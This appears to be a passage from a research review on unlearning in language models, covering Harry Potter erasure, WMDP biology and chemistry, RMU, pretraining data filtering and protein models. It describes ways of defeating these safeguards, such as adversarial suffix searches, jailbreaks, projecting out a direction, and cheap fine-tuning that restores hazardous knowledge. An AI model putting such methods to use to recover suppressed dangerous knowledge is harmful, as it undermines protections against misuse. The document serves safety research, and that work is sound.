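They suspected that distinctive names had helped and expected non-fiction to be harder because it has fewer unique terms and more abstract ideas. This is a serious limitation for dangerous domains, because a chemical reaction has no obvious generic substitute in the way that "Skyball" can replace "Quidditch" in any sentence.

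### What the edited model still knew

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran eight further tests on the published model, usually called WHP. They measured its Familiarity score at 0.09, which was 77% below the original model's, compared with a 98% drop in the original experiment. The grading may explain part of the difference, since Eldan and Russinovich found GPT-4 inaccurate at this task and checked their final results by hand.

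WHP still scored lower than the original model on familiarity with Harry Potter when Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Jailbreaks and background information about the series raised its score somewhat, and fine-tuning on part of the novels brought it close to the original model's. The fine-tuning result is hard to interpret without a comparison to a model that was never trained on the novels.

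The trivia results don't have this problem. On questions with two possible answers, WHP did nearly as well as the original model, and on short-answer questions it did slightly better. Linear probes also found the right answer to easy questions as accurately in WHP's internal activity as in the original's. A model can choose between A and B without writing any Harry Potter words. Lynch and colleagues point out that a high Familiarity score requires a model to write such words, which the fine-tuning discouraged.

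*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives an example from the same model. When asked a question that never mentioned the series, WHP correctly described the rules of Quidditch, including the term "Quaffle", but attributed the sport to Terry Pratchett's *Discworld* novels. We might expect this if the fine-tuning had weakened the link between Harry Potter's name and the contents of the books while leaving the contents in the weights.

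Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, who also tested their method on WMDP, gave several versions of Llama-2-7B-chat four-option questions about Harry Potter. The shares removed below follow from their scores:

| Model | Harry Potter questions | Share removed | MMLU | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | – | 47.0% | – |
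| WHP | 58.6% | 19% | 43.1% | 18% |
| RMU | 51.0% | 37% | 44.2% | 13% |
| ELM | 38.3% | 68% | 45.3% | 8% |

RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, scrambles the model's internal activity when the model reads text from the forget set. ELM, Gandikota and colleagues' own method, trains the model to continue such text as a novice would instead of as an expert would.

By this measure, WHP lost about the same share of its general knowledge as of its Harry Potter knowledge, so it was barely selective. ELM did much better, which suggests that WHP's poor result had more to do with the method than with how Llama stores the books. Gandikota and colleagues caution that RMU might also have done better with more tuning. Even ELM's 68% could partly reflect knowledge that was suppressed rather than erased. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) concluded that several unlearned models,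 especially larger ones, still contained suppressed knowledge of the series.

Lynch and colleagues also measured WHP's Familiarity with five related subjects: English mythology, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz*, Dungeons & Dragons and the production of the Harry Potter films. Familiarity fell for four of them and stayed the same for the other. The drops were significant for English mythology and the films, although each test had only 45 to 50 prompts. Familiarity depends on the words a model writes, so WHP may just have become less likely to use fantasy vocabulary. A trivia test on the same subjects could have shown whether it had lost the knowledge itself.

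### The MUSE benchmark

A model's familiarity with Harry Potter includes both the exact text of the novels and the facts in them, which a developer may want to remove separately. *MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation; Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measures each on its own. One of its two parts uses the Harry Potter books as the forget set, and the other uses BBC news articles. The *verbatim memory* score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the original, and the *knowledge* score measures how closely its answers to questions about the books match the correct ones. Both run from 0 to 100. The other four criteria are whether an outsider can tell that the books were in the training data, whether the model keeps other knowledge, and how well a method copes with larger forget sets and with repeated requests.

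The retain set for the books is a fan encyclopedia about Harry Potter. Shi and colleagues started with a model whose original training data did not include the novels and fine-tuned one copy on the books and the encyclopedia together. They fine-tuned a second copy on the encyclopedia alone, as a reference for what successful unlearning should look like. Some of the results:

| Model | Verbatim memory of the books | Knowledge of the books | Knowledge of the encyclopedia |
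|---|---|---|---|
| Books and encyclopedia | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Encyclopedia only | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| WHP variant | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a retention penalty | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |

The WHP variant uses a reinforced model to correct the original model's predictions as it generates text, without fine-tuning on altered text. With the encyclopedia-only model as the floor, this variant removed 96% of the verbatim memory but only 12% of the knowledge. That might satisfy a developer worried about copyright, but it would not satisfy one worried about dangerous knowledge.

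NPO (negative preference optimization) trains the model to make the text it should forget less likely. Used alone, it destroyed everything measured. With a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the encyclopedia, it brought both scores for the books close to the reference, but knowledge of the encyclopedia fell by a third.

These losses are compatible with the idea that a fictional world is easy to separate, because the boundary in MUSE falls inside that world, between novels and an encyclopedia that describe the same people and places. *GROM* (2026) calls the two sets more entangled than those in the news half for this reason, and its method needed eight times as much weight on retention for the books as for the news. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) also found the books harder than the news, with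 better forgetting often reducing retained knowledge.

When the unlearning target is the whole fictional world, the damage can be much smaller. *CALIBURN* (2026) tested several methods on Qwen2.5-7B with an extended set of MUSE questions. One of them, SatImp, cut the Harry Potter score from 46.3 to 3.0, while MMLU fell only from 71.8% to 70.1%, or about 4% of the above-chance score. The CALIBURN method cut the Harry Potter score to 0.75, but MMLU fell to 66.6%.

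Scores this close to zero are a little suspicious. The encyclopedia-only model in MUSE scored 28.9 without being trained on the novels, because some answers were in the encyclopedia and others could presumably be guessed. The two tests use different questions and models, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a model that scores almost nothing may be avoiding the subject rather than lacking the knowledge.

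MUSE alone cannot settle this. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't measure fluency, so a model that can no longer write sensible text gets the same zero for memory as one that has forgotten. The paper's own method avoided that collapse and kept other knowledge near the retrained model's level. However, it steers the model's activations and leaves the weights unchanged, so it suppresses the knowledge without removing it.

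The knowledge score can also fail in the other direction. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) omits the score for the books because it barely differed between the model before unlearning and the ideal model that unlearning was meant to approximate. The difference was probably small because the base models, unlike the one Shi and colleagues chose, had already learned a good deal about Harry Potter.

The news half of MUSE gives a clearer sign of suppression. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), fine-tuning on an unrelated task restored nearly all the verbatim memory that NPO had seemed to remove, so the text of the articles must still have been in the weights.

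### Separable without being in one place

The facts of a fictional world are connected. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) represents what a model knows about the characters as a network of relations and tests whether the model can infer a deleted relation from those that remain. If it still knows that two characters are siblings and who one's father is, deleting the fact that he is also the other's father achieves little. The knowledge also isn't tied to the novels' wording. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), generated textbook chapters about Harry Potter worked better as a forget set than excerpts from the novels did.

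Such a network could still depend on a few directions in the model. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* with a method called PISCES. Each neuron in an MLP block has an output vector, which the block adds to the token's vector in proportion to the neuron's activity. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to split these output vectors into features and selects those that mainly promote words related to the target concept. It then reverses the selected features in every neuron where they are strong.

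Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied PISCES to eleven concepts, one of them Harry Potter. In the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, accuracy on open questions about the erased concept fell to an average of 14.3% of its original level, while accuracy on MMLU stayed at 97.2% of its original level. Accuracy on similar subjects, which for Harry Potter included *The Lord of the Rings*, fell to 84.1%, so either the features were not exclusive to their concepts or the edits disturbed others. Fine-tuning on related text that left out the answers restored accuracy on the erased concepts to 51.5% of its original level, so some of the knowledge had evidently survived outside the edited features. The same fine-tuning restored accuracy to 79.4% after erasure with RMU and 85.4% after erasure with ELM.

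The best evidence of clean separation comes from a model designed for it. Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on web text and the seven novels, using the removable "sink" neurons described in the previous section. They sorted the web text into 5,000 topics and treated the novels as one more, giving each topic its own combination of sinks from a shared pool. With the novels' sinks off, the model did no better than one trained without the novels at predicting their text or answering 200 fill-in-the-blank questions. It also relearned the novels no faster, whereas fine-tuning quickly restored them in an ordinary model that had unlearned them with NPO.

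This experiment includes the comparison that Lynch and colleagues lacked, so it is good evidence that the novels were separable, although web text probably contains a lot about Harry Potter and both models would have kept whatever they learned from it. Like the Wikipedia articles, the novels shared their sinks with other topics, so a fictional world can be separable without being stored in one place. But in a model without sinks, a low score on Harry Potter questions does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

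## Biology: viruses and other pathogens

### Specialist facts and ordinary biology

Dangerous biology, unlike Harry Potter, has no vocabulary of its own. A paper on how a virus became more transmissible describes much the same cells, enzymes and laboratory methods as a paper on a vaccine. The dangerous material differs mostly in its specialist findings about particular pathogens. Li and colleagues divide the subject into three levels: general biology (such as what mitochondria do), expert-level virology, and directions for making a weapon. WMDP tests the middle level. The hope is that a model without that knowledge could not produce directions for a weapon but would still know general biology.

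The middle level mixes dangerous and useful knowledge. WMDP's biology questions cover six areas, including the history of biological weapons, research that enhances pathogens, and methods for reconstructing viruses. But 228 of the 1,273 questions concern viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells and are valuable in gene therapy. BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts for testing which biology questions a model refuses, sorts topics by who should have access to them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) lists its three tiers: a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and related biology that should be open to everyone.

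O'Brien and colleagues encountered the overlap when they built a filter for *Deep Ignorance*. They used a language model to extract scientific keywords from 15,231 papers of the kind that WMDP's biology questions draw on. They kept a keyword only if those papers, rather than general biology papers, accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. That left 6,178 terms. Even so, a random sample of 100 includes "bioinformatics", "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells) and Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme used in routine DNA tests. They flagged every document with two or more of these terms. On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, this rule caught 98% of the documents they wanted to remove, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else.

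### Unlearning with RMU

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) edits a model that has already learned the subject. The forget set for biology consists of papers from the medical database PubMed, including those behind the WMDP questions. The procedure does not use the questions themselves. It works as follows:

1. Li and colleagues choose one layer and draw a random direction *u*, a vector of length 1 that stays fixed from then on.
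2. The model reads a text from the forget set. For each token *t*, they take the vector *M*(*t*) that the chosen layer produces and measure its squared distance from a target, *c*·*u*, where the number *c* sets the target's length. The average over tokens is the forget loss.
3. The model and a frozen copy of the original both read a text from the retain set. The retain loss is the average squared distance between the model's vector *M*(*t*) and the original's, *M*₀(*t*).
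4. Training changes the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it to lower the combined loss, then repeats from step 2.

In symbols:

*L* = average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖² on forget texts + *α* · average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖² on retain texts

where *α* sets how much weight retention gets. In two dimensions, with *u* = (0.8, 0.6) and *c* = 100, training would pull a vector such as (3, 4), whose length is 5, toward (80, 60), which is 20 times as long. The layers above have never had to process vectors like that, and they fail to.

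An earlier version of RMU steered the vectors toward what a novice's might look like. Li and colleagues found that the direction hardly mattered and that the method worked because it made the vectors longer, so they switched to a random direction. RMU therefore needs no information about where the model stores its knowledge of virology, and it can succeed even if most of that knowledge is in layers it never changes.

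The retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles on many subjects. Li and colleagues had also collected general biology papers to use as retain texts, but RMU performed better when the retain texts were quite different from the forget texts. As a result, nothing in the loss specifically protected harmless biology. The same edit also targeted cybersecurity. The table gives scores in percent before and after RMU, with the share removed in brackets.

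| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU virology | MMLU college biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 (84%) | 52.4 → 25.9 (97%) | 68.1 → 63.2 (11%) | 58.1 → 57.1 (3%) |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 (89%) | 57.2 → 22.3 (108%) | 88.9 → 84.0 (8%) | 72.6 → 70.6 (4%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 (82%) | 50.0 → 34.3 (63%) | 82.6 → 81.3 (2%) | 68.2 → 67.1 (3%) |

After RMU, Zephyr and Yi kept nearly all of their accuracy on college biology but fell to about chance on virology, which medical students are supposed to learn. This drop barely changes the MMLU average. Li and colleagues count it as unlearning too much. One could also argue that MMLU's virology questions partly test what RMU was meant to remove. They overlap so heavily with WMDP that O'Brien and colleagues left them out of their own tests of harmless knowledge. Either way, RMU did not separate dangerous virology from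 introductory virology.

How entangled hazardous biology appears to be with general biology depends heavily on the unlearning method. SSD, an older method, removed 35% of Zephyr's above-chance score on WMDP biology and 50% of its score on college biology. From that result alone, we would have called the two subjects inseparable. SCRUB, another older method, removed 51% of the first score and 34% of the second.

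### What RMU leaves behind

If RMU merely hides the knowledge, its low scores are weak evidence about separability, and there are several signs that it does hide a good deal. One is that the three edited models scored only 31% to 34% on WMDP's biology questions, while O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option, which requires no knowledge of virology, gives 46%. Scores that low suggest that the models were struggling to process the questions, as well as or instead of lacking the answers.

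The edited Yi-34B also wrote nonsense when Li and colleagues attacked it with an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that will make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. On one biology prompt, the original model complied within 50 steps. After RMU, the model was still producing repetitive gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the unlearning was robust, but a model that only lacked the knowledge ought to write a fluent wrong answer.

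*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* tests this idea by projecting a single direction out of an edited model's activity, the same operation that deleted concept A in the triangle example. Here it had the opposite effect, making the model mostly coherent again on hazardous topics and restoring a significant part of its knowledge, though not all. The paper concludes that RMU works both by flooding the model's activity with junk and by making some deeper change that leaves part of the knowledge inaccessible even after the junk is gone. The recovered knowledge had been suppressed rather than removed, but this experiment can't show whether the rest was removed or just better hidden.

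RMU does provide good evidence about access. While editing Yi-34B, Li and colleagues tracked the length of the model's activation vectors on general biology papers that they had collected but not used in the loss. These vectors stayed close to their original lengths, while those for the forget papers grew enormously after about 200 steps. Changing three layers was enough to make the model treat the two kinds of paper differently, so its activity must already have distinguished them. The test was fairly easy, since they had used keywords to keep hazardous topics out of the general papers. Borderline papers, where a developer would most want a clear distinction, were mostly missing.

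Guo and colleagues (AAAI 2026) try to target unlearning more precisely by estimating each layer's "knowledge density", meaning how much of the harmful knowledge it holds, and concentrating on the densest layers. This ranking can be useful even if the knowledge is spread across many layers. In a model with 32 layers, an even spread would put about 3% in each, so a layer with three times the average density would still hold less than a tenth of the total. Each layer also holds a lot of harmless knowledge. And given Hase and colleagues' results on single facts, we shouldn't assume that the layer where a measurement locates knowledge is the best one to edit.

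### Leaving the texts out

O'Brien and colleagues filtered most of the relevant texts out of the training data, which avoids the question of what remains in the weights after a finished model is edited. Each of their models had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English web documents, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with far more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions. They stopped training at that point because the unfiltered model had reached 50% on WMDP biology, so none of the models was especially capable for its size.

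The filter had up to two stages. The list of 6,178 terms came first, and about 92% of the web documents passed it. A small language model, fine-tuned on 198,184 labeled documents to recognize unwanted ones, could then review the flagged documents and restore some. The *strong* filter skipped this review and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. The *weak* filter was the same in the main phase but included the review in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. Even using the review in both phases added less than 1% to the training compute. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining documents twice, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

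| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, robust multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

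The filters removed a much larger share of the above-chance score on one biology test than on the other. On the robust multiple-choice questions, which models could not guess from the options alone, the strong filter removed 42% and the weak filter 50%. The other test measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together. On that test, the strong filter removed 105% and the weak filter 84%. These two percentages are imprecise because the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, but the difference between the tests is too large to be noise.

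Some of the score that remained on the multiple-choice test after filtering may reflect real knowledge that the filter missed or that a model can work out from ordinary biology. Some of it is probably test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false versions of the hazardous papers, expecting this to lower the scores further, but it often raised them. Because false papers can't teach correct virology, the researchers suspect that the extra biology-themed text made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

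Filtering caused no measured net loss outside biology. The strong filter reduced the above-chance MMLU score by 9% and the weak filter by less than 1%, so reviewing the flagged documents seems to have been worthwhile. The separate measure of harmless biology covers only the high-school and college questions. We therefore don't know how much the filters reduced knowledge of introductory virology, where RMU did most of its damage.

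Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported a weaker effect from a broader filter in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which cut the above-chance score on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% while preserving useful abilities. That figure covers all four subjects, so it can't be compared directly with the results for biology.

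### Relearning and reading

O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one that they had edited by circuit breaking. This method, a close relative of RMU, trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text are perpendicular to the original ones. Before any tampering, the edited model did better than the filtered ones on multiple choice and slightly worse when answers were scored separately. They then fine-tuned all the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its score on dangerous biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. General Wikipedia articles could hardly have taught the specialist material, so the circuit-broken model must have retained it.

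A determined attacker would use more relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on two passes through the WMDP biology papers, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. The attack was still brief compared with pretraining. It used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training run and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, but they think assembling good texts would be harder for an attacker, especially on topics more dangerous than those in WMDP.

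Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous-proxy papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such abstracts, although its user could also search for them directly.

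Those answers also suggest that the filter had removed specific findings but left the models with enough biology and reading ability to understand the findings when they saw them. That understanding comes from the ordinary biology that developers want to keep. Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstracts, presumably because it disrupts the processing of a topic wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering protected better against several attacks than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions.

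### Protein models

Biologists also use protein language models, which are trained on proteins instead of English text. Each token is an amino acid, one of the units that make up a protein's chain, and the model learns to predict amino acids that are hidden during training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained one such model, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without filtering the training data. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

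Viral proteins are easier to filter than text about viruses because databases record which organism each protein comes from. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, which together made up 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

Removing all viral proteins worsened the model's predictions for viral proteins but had little effect on those for non-viral ones. One test compares the model's predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orderings match. In the largest model, the removal lowered the average correlation by 0.124 over 31 viral experiments and left it essentially unchanged over 186 non-viral ones. The loss on hidden amino acids in non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any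 model size.

Filtering also had a larger effect in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved equally. Each model was trained only once, so the exact trend is uncertain.

These averages hide large differences between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for over three quarters of the largest model's extra loss on viral proteins and were the only family whose mutation scores clearly fell. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation dropped by just 0.018. The unfiltered model predicted retroviruses best, so filtering had the most to remove there. A small drop for another family may mean that the model learned little about it, and isn't evidence that its proteins are entangled with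 the rest.

A model's knowledge of one virus family seems to come mostly from that family's own sequences. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viruses from the training data of the 650-million-parameter model, its predictions for the others hardly changed. Some ability also transferred from harmless data. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins brought it 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning on one set of viral experiments, and 33% of the way on another. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained.

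Fine-tuning on the missing viral sequences restored nearly everything. The most expensive case, predicting hidden amino acids with the largest model, took under $80 of computing. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is less than half a percent of the computation used in the original training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of O'Brien's attack on the language models costs about $50, and they interpret 10,000 steps as roughly the amount of training needed for recovery, not as a sign of durability. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls the method selective "but not necessarily durable". For genome models, which read DNA, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning sometimes restores filtered knowledge quickly, and that dual-use signals may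 remain in a filtered model's activity.

The protein results show why relearning tests need a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge. The filtered models had no earlier knowledge of the viral proteins to recover, yet they caught up with little additional training. They could do this because they had already learned how proteins work in general and the viral sequences were public.

### What filtering says about an unfiltered model

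The filtering studies show that knowledge of pathogens is fairly localized in the *training data*. A small share of the documents or sequences supplies most of this knowledge, and the model's other abilities depend little on that share. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering works better for precise knowledge than for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can learn without any particular document.

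Filtering text about pathogens out of the training data tests whether a model's other knowledge depends on that subject, but it doesn't show whether an unfiltered model stores the subject in separate weights. Two subjects can share weights even if neither depends on the other.

In the triangle example from the section on superposition, deleting A from the trained network also damaged B and C. If the network had never seen A, it could have put B and C at right angles, giving each its own dimension. It would then represent both perfectly, and handle them better than the original network did when both were active. In this case, filtering A out of the training data appears to avoid the damage entirely.

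Something similar may have happened in the protein models. At the two largest sizes, the filtered models were 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better than the unfiltered ones at predicting which parts of a *non-viral* protein touch each other. This could be because filtering freed space, or because the filtered models trained on more non-viral proteins in the same number of steps.

The success of filtering therefore doesn't show whether virology is localized or diffuse in an unfiltered model. It does show that a model can be good at general biology without absorbing the specialist findings. To learn where those findings are in an ordinary model, researchers have to examine or edit it, for instance by removing its biology features, or compare it with a model that never learned them. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models, which share an architecture, partly for this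 purpose. They note that little research so far has examined what deep ignorance looks like inside a network.

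## Chemistry

WMDP includes about 400 questions on chemistry, but Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method, RMU, only to biology and cybersecurity. They were "more uncertain" whether the safety benefits of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the harm to a model's general abilities. TIME's *Researchers Develop New Technique to Wipe Dangerous Knowledge From AI Systems* gives two more specific reasons. The researchers thought that dangerous knowledge was "much more tightly intertwined" with general knowledge in chemistry than in biology or cybersecurity, and that chemical knowledge could do less damage.

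This decision was a judgement, and the paper contains no experiment in which removing dangerous chemistry harmed general chemistry. The belief that chemical weapons would do less damage is also unrelated to how a model stores chemistry, so the decision is only weak evidence that chemistry is diffuse.

When Li and colleagues used an early version of RMU to unlearn biology and cybersecurity, chemistry scores also fell, from 44.2% to 40.5% for Zephyr-7B and from 54.4% to 50.2% for Yi-34B. The models lost 19% and 14% of their above-chance chemistry scores, compared with 4% and 8% on MMLU. Drops that small could be noise, and they don't show whether dangerous chemistry is separable from harmless chemistry.

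### The argument from shared reactions

Neither the paper nor the article spells out why chemistry should be so intertwined, but the argument presumably goes like this:

1. Making a chemical weapon takes largely the same reactions, equipment and safety precautions as making a medicine or a pesticide.
2. A developer cannot remove knowledge that serves both purposes from only one of them.
3. Removing what an attacker needs therefore damages a model's general chemistry.

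Dangerous and harmless chemistry overlap most in laboratory work, which is only part of an attack. The threat model in the WMDP paper also includes obtaining materials and transporting and deploying the weapon. Of the 412 chemistry questions in the first release, 119 concerned synthesis, purification or analysis. Another 121 concerned obtaining materials, deploying a weapon or evading detection, and few of those would come up in a chemistry course. Li and colleagues also expect most attackers to work without the suppliers and equipment that a regulated chemist relies on, so some of the laboratory knowledge they need is unusual too.

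The questions may also make the overlap look larger than it is. Topics such as synthesis include both harmless and very dangerous material, and Li and colleagues chose questions near the boundary to avoid publishing the most dangerous material. Knowledge of actual weapons could be more specialized than the knowledge these questions test.

No method can delete a single piece of knowledge, such as how to distill a liquid, for harmful uses while keeping it for legitimate ones. But two different pieces of knowledge can be separable even if they share weights, like the difference and the sum in the two-weight model. A developer also doesn't have to remove everything an attacker needs. A model that no longer knows which compounds are chemical weapons or which precursors they require may be of little help to an attacker, even if it can still explain distillation.

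A list of agents and precursors consists of facts about named things, so it might be separable even if the skill of synthesis is not. But removing the list might not achieve much. A user could look up a compound and put its structure in the prompt, and a model that is good at planning syntheses might then work out a route it had never read. Similarly, O'Brien's filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included the relevant abstract. As models get better at chemistry, a missing list provides less protection and the argument depends more on the general skill.

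Li and colleagues tested whether removal damages neighboring knowledge, again with the early version of RMU. They removed each of three academic subjects from Zephyr-7B and measured the effect on a neighboring subject that they wanted to keep.

| Subject removed | Its score | Neighbor | Neighbor's score | Share of neighbor removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2% | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5% | 11% |
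| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0% | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8% | 43% |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9% | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4% | 84% |

Physics relies on mathematics about as heavily as weapons synthesis relies on general chemistry, yet removing physics knowledge from Zephyr barely affected its mathematics. So a subject can be removed without much damage to another subject it depends on. But Zephyr had little knowledge of mathematics to begin with, and Li and colleagues had removed most equations from the physics textbooks they used as the forget set.

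The damage seems to depend on how closely a text resembles the forget set, since RMU disrupts a model whenever it processes similar text. A question about jurisprudence reads much like one about law, and a harmless synthesis reads much like a dangerous one. The worry about chemistry is therefore reasonable for methods like RMU, even if the model's knowledge of harmless and dangerous syntheses is separable in principle.

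### Attempts to unlearn chemistry

Few researchers have tested the worry directly, partly because they lacked a public forget set for chemistry. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) left out the chemistry questions for that reason. More recent work often leaves chemistry out too. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) covers only biology and cybersecurity, and the forgetting score in *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines only those two.

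In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used a private collection of hazardous chemistry texts to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to unlearn chemistry separately from other domains. They then attacked the edited models with 24 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them on hazardous chemistry. They also tested their own method, TAR, which simulates short fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to resist them.

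| Method | WMDP chemistry | After attacks (average) | Other MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 47.8% | 68.2% |
| RMU | 27.5% | 46.0% | 67.6% |
| TAR | 28.4% | 27.1% | 56.5% |

RMU removed 89% of the above-chance chemistry score and only 1% of the score on the other subjects. This may not refute the original judgement, because the MMLU score left out subjects related to the target domain. Those presumably include high-school and college chemistry, where we would expect losses if the argument is right.

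Fine-tuning also almost fully restored the score, so RMU had probably suppressed the knowledge. TAR resisted the attacks but lowered the above-chance score on the other subjects by 27%. Those subjects have little to do with chemistry, and TAR did similar damage when the target was biology, so the method explains the loss better than entanglement with chemistry does.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tried to find the parts of a model that hazardous chemistry depends on before editing them. Their method, LOCUS, works in four steps:

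1. They pair hazardous questions with harmless rewrites on the same technical topic.
2. They swap the activity of one component of the model between the two versions and measure how much the model's preference for the right answer changes. Components with large effects become candidates for editing.
3. In those components, they find the directions that distinguish hazardous questions from their harmless versions, subtract whatever overlaps with directions used for general text, and weaken what remains.
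4. They fine-tune a small share of the candidates' weights to lower the hazardous score further.

LOCUS cut Qwen3-8B's chemistry score from 59.9% to 38.9%, removing 60% of the above-chance score. In two smaller models, it removed 53% and 48%. The models kept about 95% of their original performance on five general benchmarks.

In the swaps, chemistry appeared no more diffuse than the other domains. In Qwen3-8B, the top fifth of components accounted for 48.9% of the total effect for chemistry, 47.6% for biology and 44.8% for cybersecurity. In each of the other models, the three domains were within two points of one another. As with causal tracing, though, these figures don't show where a model stores the answers.

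Das and Roy also measured how much the hazardous directions overlapped with those used for general text, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (entirely contained). The overlap ranged from about 0.19 to 0.32 across models and domains. In Qwen3-8B, the general directions span at most 64 of 4,096 dimensions, so random directions would overlap with them by about 0.016 or less. Hazardous knowledge therefore shares much more with general ability than expected by chance, though most of it lies outside the general directions.

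None of the five benchmarks is specific to chemistry, and even a collapse in MMLU's two chemistry subjects would barely lower its average. The chemistry test is also small. Das and Roy held out a fifth of the WMDP questions, or about 82, so a single run has a sampling margin of nearly 11 points. The drop in Qwen3-8B is large enough to be convincing, but small differences between domains could be sampling error.

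Other studies leave the same gap. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) removes biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge in succession, but its retain set covers language and social science. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports hazardous scores close to chance in all three domains and uses MMLU to measure what remained. The chemistry results in *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), discussed later in the comparison of domains within the same models, are also hard to reconcile with the original judgement.

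The evidence on chemistry is thin. Several methods can lower a model's score on dangerous chemistry, but these experiments don't show whether the edited models can still do harmless chemistry, which was Li and colleagues' concern.

### Filtering chemistry from the training data

In the main filtering experiment that covers chemistry, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch. One model's training data included documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other's excluded them. Both models saw the same number of examples.

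The classifiers compared included a small language model fine-tuned on labeled examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written policy on harmful content in its prompt, and simple word statistics. Another method flagged a document if a model specialized in harmful text predicted it much better than an ordinary model did.

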